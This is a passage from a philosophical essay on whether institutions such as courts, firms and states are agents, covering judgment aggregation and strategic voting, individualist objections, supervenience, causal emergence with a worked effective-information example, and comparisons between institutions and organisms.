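Steps 1 and 2 are fairly secure. Step 1 should require only that a group can notice and repair its contradictions, since people are not perfectly consistent either. Step 2 restates the theorem. Step 3 is a factual claim about particular groups. Step 4 does not hold for all groups that stay consistent. If the members can be arranged in List's line, the group's judgments match those of the person in the middle, and if a dictator decides, they match the dictator's. Pettit accepts that a group with a dictator might be better described as one person with extra power. The argument may therefore not apply to a firm whose founder decides everything, though it does apply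 to a committee of seven.

Step 5 is the weakest. The court's finding on liability differs from what most of its judges think, but anyone who knows the rule and how the judges voted on the premises can work out the finding without supposing that the court has a mind. An individualist can therefore accept the dilemma and still treat the finding as shorthand for something more complicated than a majority opinion. But the dilemma does refute a simpler individualism. Quinton translates a claim about what a group thinks into a claim that all or most of its members think it. This may work for the industrial working class, but it gives the wrong answer for the court and turns a true statement about the workers' company into a false one.

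### When members vote strategically

The argument so far has assumed that members say what they think. But a member who knows that the premises will settle the conclusion has a reason to misreport her views on them. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, give the example of a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another thinks she is good only at teaching, and the third only at research. If they vote honestly on the premises, the candidate gets tenure, although two of the three members think she should not.

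Now suppose the members care only about the outcome. The member who admires only her research can block her by voting that her research is poor, and the member who admires only her teaching can do the same with her teaching. Voting against her on both premises never gives either of them a worse outcome than voting honestly, and sometimes gives a better one. If they do this, the committee will conclude that she is poor at both teaching and research, although most of its members think she is good at each.

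Dietrich and List proved that this problem is hard to avoid. To rule out manipulation, the group's judgment on each claim must depend only on the votes on that claim, and extra support for a claim must never cause the group to reject it. When questions are connected as the committee's are, only dictatorships meet these conditions for every claim while always giving complete and consistent judgments and leaving every open question to the votes. Voting only on tenure would remove the incentive to lie, but the committee would have no view about the candidate's teaching or research. Dietrich and List also found that if members care only about outcomes, voting on premises and voting on the conclusion lead to the same decision. In that case, there is no gap between the group's conclusion and the majority's, and the realist argument relies on that gap.

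But members who can manipulate the result do not always have a reason to. Those who mainly want the group to get the premises right, whom Dietrich and List call reason-oriented, have no incentive to misreport their judgments on the premises.

In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen uses strategic voting to object to realism itself. He imagines a political party whose members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two thirds of them do not want the party to support cuts in emissions, so they vote that emissions do not cause warming. An outsider who treated the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence would predict the opposite. To understand what happened, the outsider would have to treat the members as the agents. The tenure committee illustrates his point better, because these party members already have enough votes to defeat the policy honestly, by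 denying that warming would oblige the party to support cuts. Moen suggests that lying may still be worthwhile as insurance, in case colleagues change their minds or are lying too.

In discussing strategic voting in their 2011 book, List and Pettit noted that a group might even deny something every member believes, if each expects the others to deny it and prefers to conform. They proposed that groups choose procedures that make honesty worthwhile, or encourage members to care about reasons more than outcomes, perhaps by giving honest members more esteem. Moen replies that suitable procedures exist only in lucky cases, and that changing what members care about assumes better people than groups have. List and Pettit themselves said that their theory should work for real people who behave strategically.

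Moen is right that a theory of group agency cannot assume that members are honest, but his conclusion is too strong. How often members misreport their views is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal. Members are most tempted to misreport in a small committee where they know how their votes will combine and care mainly about the result. An engineer who files one of fifty reports may not know what decision it will affect, though she may well be tempted if she knows it will get a project cancelled.

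A false judgment can also be predictable. Once the party has officially denied that emissions cause warming, an outsider can expect it to oppose the next climate bill and repeat the denial in its manifesto. People also deny inconvenient evidence, and they are still agents. Moen replies that people don't have smaller agents inside them who do the lying, which may be true. But we can use the intentional stance to predict behaviour without looking at inner workings, so the source of the error should matter less than whether it guides what the party does next.

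### Rovane's objection

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Carol Rovane (2014) agrees that groups can be agents, but thinks List and Pettit defend this view in the wrong way and combine it with a belief that contradicts it. She traces the dilemma to people often voting the same way for different reasons. A better voting rule can make the results consistent, but it cannot give the group reasons of its own. For example, if a philosophy department votes for a coherent package of doctoral requirements, the director of graduate studies still cannot tell students why the department chose it, only that most of her colleagues voted for it for various reasons.

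Rovane thinks a group becomes an agent by deliberating. Its members pool everything they consider relevant and work out together what it implies as a whole. One of her examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet, and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. They needed to work out together what their combined findings meant, and it would have been absurd to settle that by a vote.

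Rovane argues that this kind of deliberation also changes the members. When her department at Columbia reviewed its doctoral programme, she opposed every standard requirement except the dissertation, but she still helped weigh how demanding a language requirement should be. She holds that this reasoning took place in her head but belonged to the department's point of view, so her own point of view was smaller than a whole human being's. She calls this rational fragmentation.

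List and Pettit believe that groups can be agents, but also that human beings are natural persons, who remain whole agents whatever groups they join. Rovane argues that these beliefs are hard to hold together. If a group becomes an agent by bringing its thoughts together, then so does a human being, and nothing in nature guarantees that each body will contain exactly one agent. A student who reasons one way in a traditional immigrant home and another way at an elite high school might contain two agents. List and Pettit had called a similar suggestion "little short of comic". Rovane replied that they were laughing nervously at a conclusion their own arguments supported.

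Rovane's charge assumes that a piece of reasoning can belong to only one agent, which is doubtful. A lawyer can work out what follows from a client's position without believing it, and the reasoning is still the lawyer's. Rovane would say that a department's deliberation differs because it ends in the department's own decision. But that shows only that the reasoning belongs to the department, and it may belong to the member too. Pettit's later account requires it to belong to both. He argues that human groups differ from ant colonies because people knowingly go along with what the group requires and can be asked to justify their part in it. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists eventually left for reasons of conscience. Rovane can attribute this to the smaller points of view they had kept, but it is at least as natural to say that they had been whole persons all along, able to judge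 the project as well as contribute to it.

Rovane's objection does not help individualists, since she is a realist herself, but it may greatly reduce the number of groups that count as agents. She does not offer joint deliberation as a realistic model for very large groups, and says that the further a group's practice departs from it, the less clear the grounds for calling that group an agent. A philosophy department might sometimes meet this standard, but a ministry of forty thousand people, most of whom will never meet, almost certainly would not.

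## Whether anything acts besides the people involved

Rovane thinks that at least some groups act, while individualists think that none do. The puzzle about the three judges refuted only the simplest version of individualism. A more careful individualist can translate a statement about a group into a statement only about people, however long it has to be. For example, "The court found the defendant liable" could be shorthand for a statement about three judges, their votes on two questions, and a rule they all accept for combining the votes.

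The individualist's argument then has four steps.

1. Whatever an institution does consists of things that people do. When a supermarket chain closes a shop, someone signs a form, someone tells the staff and someone locks the door.
2. These acts are intentional because the people who perform them have intentions.
3. Once we have listed the people, their acts and intentions, and the relations between them, nothing remains for the chain itself to do or intend.
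4. So "the chain closed the shop" is shorthand for a statement about people.

List and Pettit accept step 1, and few realists would deny that the manager who signs the form has her own intentions. The dispute is about step 3, and ordinary speech does not settle it. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that "My car is burning fuel" is as grammatical as "Lehman Brothers misled its investors", yet nobody concludes that the car is an agent. French understood this, and asked whether attributing an intention to a corporation is only shorthand for attributing one to people such as its directors.

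### Real and as-if intentions

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez made what *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) calls the strongest sustained objection to French's view. His first argument was that actions always originate in a corporation's members. The corporation carries out their intentions, though he admitted that it also shapes them.

He later distinguished intrinsic intentionality from as-if intentionality. People have the intrinsic kind because beliefs and purposes literally reside in their conscious minds, while corporations have only the as-if kind. A corporation can get it in two ways. Someone may describe the corporation by analogy with a person, as when an analyst says that a bank is nervous about interest rates, or someone with authority may declare that others must treat it as if it had intentions, as often happens in law.

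Velasquez's account explains why talk of corporate intentions is so common and useful even if it is never literally true. The account depends, though, on his premise that only a conscious mind can contain a belief. List agrees that companies almost certainly have no experiences, but he denies that this matters, because his functional test depends only on what a state does. Under Velasquez's premise, the robot that rights bottles would have no beliefs either, however well it tracked the bottles.

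Some critics of corporate responsibility avoid this argument by conceding that corporations have intentions. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* grants this in Dennett's sense, which is undemanding enough to cover chess computers and apple trees. It compares a group that votes on premises to a computer, because the members build the logic into a procedure that then works out the conclusions, but it denies that anyone could build in moral agency the same way. A realist who accepted this would be right that corporations are agents, but only in a sense that is of little use to a court.

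### Many agents and one action

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of language and action, worked out the individualist translation in detail in two books on collective action, published in 2016 and 2017. He starts from plural sentences such as "The neighbours lifted the car". This can mean that each neighbour lifted it in turn, in which case there were several liftings with one agent each, or that they lifted it together, in which case there was one lifting with several agents. The sentence doesn't mention the group as a further agent on either reading. The intentions also belong to individuals, since each neighbour intends that they lift the car together according to a shared plan.

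Institutions are harder to analyse this way, because they have singular names, their members change, and one person often acts for all. Ludwig takes "the Supreme Court", for example, to refer to whoever holds the relevant offices at the time. The offices exist because people go along with the rules that define them. When an authorised official signs a treaty, her signature counts as the state's because other people have accepted an arrangement that gives it this effect. Those people are therefore also agents of what the state does, although most contribute very little.

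The analysis works well for actions. The workers who gave up a pay rise to buy a safety guard each thought this a mistake, but Ludwig can say that they did it together, by following a procedure they all accepted. The analysis works less well for beliefs. If the company's judgment is that the guard is worth the money, no worker believes this, so the translation has no believers to mention. Ludwig could say that the workers have agreed to act as if it were true, but this brings back Velasquez's distinction and the premise about consciousness.

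### Hobbes and redundant realism

Hobbes said that a state has a will, but he explained this in a way that an individualist can accept. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) associates him with the theory that a group agent comes into existence when people authorise some among them to speak and act for all. If the shareholders of a small company let its founder decide everything, then "the company wants to expand" is true because the founder wants to expand it. Pettit calls this view "redundant realism". Group agents exist on this view, but anyone could state the same facts by talking only about the founder and the shareholders who authorised her.

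The redundancy is less obvious when the authorised party is an assembly. If the assembly decides each question by majority vote, its decisions may contradict one another, leaving no consistent view for anyone to authorise. List and Pettit conclude that a group must develop "a mind of its own" to act rationally. An individualist would reply that the group only needs a better voting rule.

Townsend asks why the contradiction should matter. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of its two usual programmes, *Game of Thrones* and *Mad Men*. Two want the diving, two oppose dropping *Game of Thrones*, and two oppose dropping *Mad Men*. The majority's wishes are inconsistent, but no one has made a mistake, because each majority is a different pair of viewers. Townsend asks why we shouldn't say the same about the three judges.

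Pettit can answer that the judges have a joint purpose. Each judge intends that they decide cases together, and intends to do her part because she believes the others intend the same. All of them are aware of this. Each therefore has her own reason to avoid verdicts that nobody could carry out. Townsend agrees that if the viewers jointly bought the station, the inconsistency would become their problem too. But all these intentions belong to individuals, so the need for consistency does not show that a group agent exists.

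Pettit thinks that a collection of people becomes an agent by starting to reason as one. Townsend's main objection is that only an existing agent seems able to do this. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as a person depends partly on whether others recognise it as one. A simpler solution is for the founders to adopt a shared decision procedure as individuals, each on condition that the others do, much as business partners sign a contract. The group then doesn't need to be an agent already, but this also means that individualists are right about how institutions begin.

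### Spiegel's synchronised individuals

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that science can explain group behaviour without group agents. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to early humans who had to hunt together or starve. Each hunter had a role in pursuing a shared goal and knew that the others did too. Chimpanzees also coordinate their movements when they hunt monkeys, but Tomasello thinks each wants the monkey for itself, and after the kill they try to grab it from one another. Much later, as human groups grew, shared conventions let strangers cooperate without making personal arrangements. Spiegel thinks a group consists of individuals who have synchronised their intentions in these ways, so "Russia is waging a war" means that many people are waging it together.

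Spiegel then rejects three arguments she finds in List and Pettit's book. One is that treating a group as an agent gives simpler explanations. She replies that convenience does not show that something exists. The laws of thermodynamics are much simpler than a description of every molecule in a gas, yet physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the molecules. She does not rule out that AI-assisted research will describe more and more of what groups do in terms of individuals, although the descriptions would become more complicated.

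This is a fair objection to anyone who infers existence from convenience alone. But her comparison fits poorly with her conclusion, because physicists did not stop believing that gases have a temperature when they learned how it depends on molecules. A realist about institutions could accept that they are only as real as temperature.

Spiegel also rejects the argument that we need group agents in order to assign blame. Her example is Facebook, which US authorities fined about five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly in the Cambridge Analytica case. Like other individualists, she objects that such a fine may hurt innocent staff and spare the guilty. She prefers rules that make named people responsible for particular tasks. Her objection may be a good reason to prosecute executives more often, but a fine can be unfair or ineffective whether or not companies are agents. The remaining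 argument concerns supervenience.

Spiegel's own account fits hunters better than ministries. She holds that the members of any group must at least agree, perhaps tacitly, in wanting to belong to it. Conscripts may not want to belong to their army, and a clerk may stay in a tax office only until she finds better pay. Spiegel could count turning up for work as tacit agreement, but then the agreement explains very little about what the tax office does.

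### The same decision with different staff

Suppose the supermarket chain's board decides to close a shop in Leeds, and a regional manager called Amina signs the form. If Amina had been ill, her deputy would have signed it, and if he had resigned, the chain would have found someone else, so the shop would still have closed. If the board had decided to keep the shop, Amina would not have signed and the shop would have stayed open. The closure therefore depended on the chain's decision, not on Amina. Realists conclude that facts about the institution can explain things that facts about particular employees cannot.

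List and the philosopher Peter Menzies made this idea precise in 2009. On their account, a cause makes the difference to an effect if the effect occurs when the cause is present and not when it is absent. Amina's signature fails the second condition, because without it the deputy would have signed. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives a physical example with the same structure. The exact positions and speeds of the air particles in a room are enough to predict that a thermostat will read 20°C. But the reading required only the room's temperature, not those exact positions and speeds, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

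The reply works only when it does not matter who carries out the decision. Suppose Amina would have spent a month finding the staff other jobs, while her deputy would have locked them out without warning, and the staff go on strike only if someone locks them out. The board's decision does not settle whether there will be a strike, so any explanation of a strike has to mention the deputy. Whether the institution or the individual makes the difference can therefore vary between effects of the same decision.

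An individualist can also explain the closure. The directors voted, and someone in the right role was always going to carry out the result. This general fact about people and the rules they follow explains the closure as well as "the chain decided" does. The realist can agree and say that the chain's decision consists in this fact. The example shows that an explanation need not name particular people, but a careful individualist already accepts that.

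### Supervenience and duplicated causes

Both sides can usually agree that an institution supervenes on its members and their relations, meaning that the institution cannot differ unless something about them differs. Two courts with the same rules, the same history and the same judges holding the same views could not reach different verdicts. The reverse does not hold, because courts with different judges and different votes can reach the same verdict.

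A group's judgment on a question need not supervene on its members' judgments on that same question. On a panel of three judges who vote on premises, one may think the defendant liable while two do not. If the two dissenters reject different premises, the court will find the defendant liable, as in the earlier example. If both think that there was no breach, it will not. The judges' opinions on liability are the same in both cases, but the verdict differs because it depends on their opinions on the two premises.

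According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), List and Pettit combine two views that seem to conflict: groups literally have attitudes that we cannot analyse in terms of members' attitudes, and good explanations should not appeal to forces above individuals. They try to reconcile these views through supervenience. Spiegel objects that supervenience establishes only a logical dependence, and that a group agent cannot depend on its members unless it exists. When majority voting gives inconsistent results, she would say either that the people have failed to form a group or that they should adjust their rules. She is right that supervenience is no evidence for group agents, since an individualist can accept it too. But it does help realists answer the charge that a group agent would have to be mysterious.

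It also leads to a version of a difficulty that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised about minds and brains. The acts of Amina, the directors and the staff were enough to close the shop. An event does not normally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it, except by coincidence, as when two marksmen hit a target at the same instant. Shop closures are not coincidences of that kind. So either the chain's decision is nothing more than what these people did, or it had no effect.

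List and Pettit reply in their 2011 book with the example of a sealed flask of water that cracks as the water boils. A particular molecule starts the crack by striking the glass, but the water was hot enough that some molecule was almost certain to do this. The temperature and the molecule both help explain the crack, and the two explanations are compatible because the temperature works through the molecules. Similarly, a company's policy can make it nearly certain that some employee will do what the policy requires.

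The example answers the worry about duplication, but only because the temperature of the water is just the motion of its molecules. A realist who relies on this example has to accept that an institution adds no causal force to what its people do. That concedes less than it seems to, because if the chain's decision consists of what certain people did under certain rules, there is one cause with two descriptions, and both can be true.

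### Weak and strong emergence

People often say that an institution's agency emerges from its members. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) describes an emergent whole as one that depends on its parts for its existence at every moment, but is distinct from them and has a causal role of its own. Kim's difficulty threatens this combination, and Wilson thinks there are only two ways to save it.

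In strong emergence, the whole has a power that its parts and their relations do not have. In weak emergence, the whole has only some of its parts' powers. The email announcing the closure could close the shop, and its alert could also wake a sleeping manager. The chain's decision could close the shop but could not wake anyone. The decision therefore has fewer powers than the email and adds none, but it has the ones the closure depended on.

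Other writers distinguish weak from strong emergence by whether the behaviour of the whole can be derived from its parts. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, describes weakly emergent behaviour as following from the parts' interactions, but in such a complicated way that simulation may be the only way to derive it. Its example is a computer model of flocking birds, in which each bird follows three simple rules. Strongly emergent behaviour could not be derived from the parts even in principle. The survey notes that concrete examples of strong emergence are scarce, and that philosophers still dispute whether there are any.

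Realists need only weak emergence. If a ministry's agency were strongly emergent, the ministry could make its officials do things that no facts about the officials, their rules and their records could explain. Pettit rejects such theories, which he traces to Hegel's influence, because they appeal to a transcendent force that brings the group to life. Weak emergence is enough to explain why an outsider can predict a ministry without knowing its staff, and why the staff's behaviour can surprise all of them. Claims that groups of AI agents show emergent coordination usually need only weak emergence too. But many individualists would also accept weak emergence, so realists still have to show that some weakly emergent patterns amount to agency.

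### An example with four states

One line of research tries to show with numbers that a whole can have stronger causal relationships than its parts. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, uses effective information, a measure from Tononi's earlier research on consciousness. It measures, in bits, how much a system's present state determines its next one when an experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

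*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* illustrates the theory with a four-state system. Suppose the states describe an enquiry office with three clerks. In states A, B and C the office is open with a different clerk at the desk, and in state D it has closed for good. An open office stays open, and a random draw decides who is at the desk the next day. The table gives the probability of each state tomorrow.

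| State today | A tomorrow | B tomorrow | C tomorrow | D tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and let *q*(*j*) be the average of these probabilities over all *N* starting states. Effective information is then

EI = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) log₂[*p*(*i*, *j*) / *q*(*j*)],

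where the sum covers every pair of states with a non-zero probability. Here every *q*(*j*) is 1/4. Starting from A, B or C, each possible next state has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, which contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Starting from D, the next state has a probability of 1 instead of 1/4, which contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

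We can now merge A, B and C into a single state, "open". The system then has two states, each always followed by itself. The experimenter puts the office into each state half the time, so each *q*(*j*) is 1/2 and each starting state contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Effective information has risen from about 0.81 bits to 1 bit, although the second description leaves out who is at the desk. Hoel and his colleagues call such a rise causal emergence. They think causal relationships are stronger at the level of the whole office than at the level of its clerks.

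### Which interventions count

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson objected that the gain comes entirely from changing how often the experimenter tries each state. Three of the four states in the detailed description are open, so the experimenter tries an open office three quarters of the time, compared with half the time in the merged description. Finding out whether a day is open or closed gives about 0.81 bits of information when the odds are three to one, and 1 bit when they are even.

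The difference disappears if the experimenter uses the same odds in both descriptions. If she puts the office into states A, B and C one sixth of the time each, and into D half the time, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. If she instead applies the original odds to the merged description, it gives 0.81 bits. Aaronson adds that someone who knows the detailed state can always predict at least as well as someone who knows only the merged one. For example, anyone who knows that clerk B is at the desk also knows that the office is open.

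*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a case that involves no chance. Each of two places in a software system may be faulty, and a fault in one spreads to both by the next cycle. Merging the two single-fault states raises effective information from 0.811 to 0.918 bits. If the modeller assigns the detailed states the probabilities that the merged description implies, the detailed description also yields 0.918 bits.

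In *a primer on causal emergence*, on his website The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel replied that using the same odds at both levels makes the description of the whole depend on the details. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would then have to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". This seems absurd, since an ordinary experiment would flip the switch each way equally often. Hoel accepts that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causal strength. His 2025 theory uses sufficiency and necessity as its basic measures instead, but it still gives every state equal weight at each level.

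Hoel has a good case for equal odds when the question concerns only the switch and the bulb, but that doesn't make the two levels comparable when each uses its own odds. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) includes a version with seven interchangeable states instead of three, in which the detailed score is only just over half a bit while the merged score stays at 1. As the number of such states grows, the detailed score falls towards zero. Hiring more clerks would therefore increase the office's causal emergence without making an open office any more certain to stay open. A modeller could produce the same increase without any hiring, by recording irrelevant details about each clerk, such as what they had for lunch.

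Merging can also hide differences that matter. Hoel defines putting a system into a merged state as averaging over the detailed states that make up the merged one, and one of his examples merges states with different effects. If clerk C lost half the forms he received, "the office is open" would describe an average of good and bad service that no visitor got. A visitor would want to know which clerk was on duty, just as the supermarket's staff needed to know which manager was coming.

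The numbers therefore do not show that institutions have causal powers beyond those of their members. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. Nobody can open or close an office without affecting particular people and things, so every intervention on the whole is also an intervention on the parts. Dewhurst thinks the theory supports only the weaker claim that a coarse description can be better for prediction and control. He suggests treating what the theory identifies as real patterns in Dennett's sense, like the pattern in the stockbroker's orders that the Martians would miss.

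This weaker claim is true of many institutions. Whether the office opens tomorrow depends on whether it is open today, not on who is at the desk. Anyone can see this from the table without calculating effective information. But even a large and genuine gain would not make the office an agent. As described, it has no goals and keeps no record of its surroundings. The survey's standard example of causal emergence is a gas. Its temperature and pressure obey simpler laws than its molecules do, but no one thinks a gas has goals.

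### What each side has to deny

The individualist's conclusion follows from step 3 only if an event wholly made up of people's acts cannot also be the act of something else. Realists must deny this. They can point out that everything Amina does consists of things her cells do, yet nobody infers that Amina does nothing. Velasquez would answer that Amina is conscious and a supermarket chain is not. Spiegel would add that, apart from the comparison between individuals and groups, we have reasons to believe in individual minds but none to believe in group minds.

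Realists instead rely on the premise that something really has beliefs and goals if it has states that function as beliefs and goals, reliably enough that an observer who ignored them would miss a pattern in its behavior. Individualists must deny this and hold that a real belief or goal requires something more, such as a conscious mind.

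## How institutions compare with living organisms

Individualists who think agency requires more than working beliefs and goals usually mean that it requires consciousness. Theorists of life instead hold that a real agent must keep itself in existence, and that its goals come from that need. A thermostat left in a drawer for a year is still a thermostat, but a bacterium that stops taking in food eventually falls apart. Firms and states also need constant upkeep, so on this view they may have a better claim to agency than many machines.

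### Agency as self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that an agent must draw its own boundary, actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings, and do so by standards that come from itself. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It makes the membrane that separates it from the water, it steers by changing how its flagella rotate, and it does well or badly depending on whether it finds what its metabolism needs.

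The condition about boundaries excludes collections that exist only because an observer groups their parts. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents were like this, each would need an observer to pick it out, that observer, being an agent too, would need another, and the explanation would never end.

An agent can regulate its dealings with the world without using much energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. A diver falls in almost the same way as someone who slips off a cliff, but the diver caused the fall with their own muscles. The movement must also be able to succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the patient's body but serves none of the patient's goals. When a cat keeps her kitten warm, the kitten gets what it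 needs through its mother's action rather than its own.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would meet these conditions as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps sustain at least one other, so each would run down on its own. The network is an agent if it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Cells are not part of this definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that such networks might exist at a social scale.

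A bakery fits the description fairly well. Sales pay for flour and wages, the bakers turn flour into bread, and the bread brings in sales. If any of these stopped, the others would soon stop too. The bakery stops making a loaf that sells badly and finds a second supplier when the first becomes unreliable. The definition also gives the bakery a boundary. A large mill that sells it flour is part of its surroundings, because the mill would carry on without the bakery. But a small farm that grows rye only for the bakery, and that the bakery could not replace, is part of the same network, whoever owns the farm. This boundary may therefore differ from the one in company law.

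In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that this approach can establish that systems containing humans are agents, whereas accounts based on intention cannot. The approach does exclude some systems. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and a colleague applied the same conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models were not agents.

The condition about standards is harder for institutions to meet. A bakery has to cover its costs, and this standard comes from how it works. But if its owner closes it while it is profitable because she wants to retire, the bakery has not failed. Some institutions even plan to close. The committee that organised the 2012 London Olympics had to stay solvent only so that it could stage the Games, and it wound itself up afterwards. The committee would still easily pass the functional test. Survival may explain where a bacterium's goals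 come from, but founders, laws and members can give an institution goals that have little to do with its survival.

Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the regulation cannot come from a central controller that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. They would count such a controller as an outside constraint on the system. A benefits office that applies a formula it cannot change would have difficulty meeting this requirement, as it did with the causal test. A company's board is different if reports from below, shortages of money and threats of resignation change its decisions.

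### Cooperation and conflict among the parts

Being an agent and being an organism may be different things. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) start from the fact that every organism originated as a group of simpler units, as when free-living cells came together to form animals. They propose that an organism is a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously, with hardly any conflict. The features they list as inessential include physical contiguity, close genetic relatedness, development from a single cell and membership of one species. Having unrelated staff in different cities therefore doesn't by itself disqualify a firm from being an organism.

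In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha sets a similar requirement for treating an organism as an agent. The organism must have unity of purpose, meaning that its traits contribute to a single overall goal instead of working against one another. A gene that spreads by damaging sperm that do not carry it breaks this unity, because it gains by harming the animal.

| | Bacterium | Ant colony | Firm | State |
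|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws its own boundary | Yes, by making its membrane | Yes, ants recognise nestmates by smell and attack strangers | Partly, it hires and dismisses, but contracts and company law also define it | Largely, though recognition by other states matters |
| Has standards set by its own survival | Yes | Yes | Partly, since owners can close or sell a healthy firm | Largely, though Czechoslovakia dissolved itself peacefully |
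| Regulates its dealings with its surroundings | Yes, for example by swimming towards food | Yes, for example by sending out more foragers | Yes, for example by changing prices and suppliers | Yes, for example through diplomacy and trade policy |
| High cooperation, low conflict | Yes, apart from some parasitic DNA | Yes in most species with sterile workers | Varies | Varies, and can collapse into civil war |
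| Unity of purpose | Yes, with the same exception | Mostly, though queen and workers may favour different numbers of males | Partial | Usually weaker than in a firm |

The firm and the state do quite well on the first three rows and much less well on the last two, roughly as one would expect of an agent that is not an organism.

These judgements can change. *Contextual organismality* criticises giving each group a fixed position on a graph of cooperation against conflict, because the balance depends on ecological circumstances. The balance also changes in firms, whose departments may work together closely during a flood and compete for money the following month. How much conflict large organisations usually contain is an empirical question.

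### What the members keep for themselves

An ant colony cooperates so well largely because of how ants breed. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with only one male in her life. Relatedness is the chance that two animals share a gene through common descent. A worker in such a colony has an average relatedness of 0.5 to the queen's other offspring, the same as she would have to her own, so she loses nothing genetically by raising a sibling instead of a daughter. If the queen had mated with many males, the average would have fallen towards 0.25, and workers would have had more reason to breed for themselves. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* holds more generally that a group evolves into an individual to the extent that its members' genetic interests coincide.

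The clerks in a tax office, by contrast, have their own children, and collecting more tax does little for those children's prospects. The office therefore has to keep securing the clerks' cooperation through pay, promotion, rules and loyalty. If it stopped paying them, most would leave, whereas a liver cell cannot leave the body.

People can also belong to several institutions at once, and these can make conflicting demands on them. In a strike, a clerk who belongs to a trade union has to choose between the union and her office. Queller and Strassmann, in *What is an organism?*, list stable membership among the features of typical organisms. Organisms do replace their cells, and human red blood cells last only about four months, but a red blood cell does not move to another body or belong to two at once.

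Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, makes the best case that people are nevertheless becoming parts of something larger. He hypothesises that human society is undergoing the kind of transition that once turned cells into animals, and he applies three measures that he and others had used to study the evolution of animals and insect colonies. The first is the size of the largest political unit, which grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion over about 12,000 years. The second is specialisation, which rose from perhaps two to four distinct roles in Palaeolithic societies to more than ten crafts and professions in the first Mesopotamian cities and 5,412 occupations in a current American list. The third is inseparability, meaning that individuals or small groups cannot survive and reproduce in complete isolation from the larger society. Carmel thinks this has been nearly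 complete since the first cities. He acknowledges the objection that people have divided loyalties.

His evidence shows that people depend on society in general, but not that they depend on any particular institution. A pastry cook could not produce her own medicine, shoes and electricity, but she can leave one bakery on Friday and start at another on Monday. Her specialisation makes her unable to live alone, but it may also make it easier for her to change employers. For most people, leaving a state is much harder than leaving a firm, so states resemble organisms more than firms do in this respect.

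The philosopher Schwitzgebel suggests in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) that a state may literally be an organism. Farmers feed people who do not farm, roads distribute the food, doctors repair the members, and soldiers defend the whole. States also reproduce by splitting, as the United States did from Britain, and the offspring inherit some traits. These observations are true, but they mostly concern what a state does for its members. They leave out that members can disagree about whether the state should exist, and sometimes fight over it.

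### Levin and the size of goals

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, would place a bacterium, an ant colony and a firm on a single scale. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he proposes comparing agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium responds to the local sugar concentration and to how it has changed over the last few seconds. A dog can care about a whole neighbourhood. A person can work for something on another continent, or for a result that will come after her death.

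Levin developed this view from experiments on how bodies take shape. When his laboratory produced tadpoles with eyes and other facial organs in the wrong places, most of the organs moved, often by unusual routes, until the frogs had largely normal faces. Levin takes this as evidence that a group of cells can pursue a goal, because the cells reached the same result from different starting points. He thinks electrical signals between cells help store such goals. In his experiments, disrupting the signals could start cancer-like behaviour without genetic damage, and restoring them could keep cells with cancer-causing genes from forming tumours. In his view, a cancer cell's goals have shrunk from maintaining an organ to feeding and dividing.

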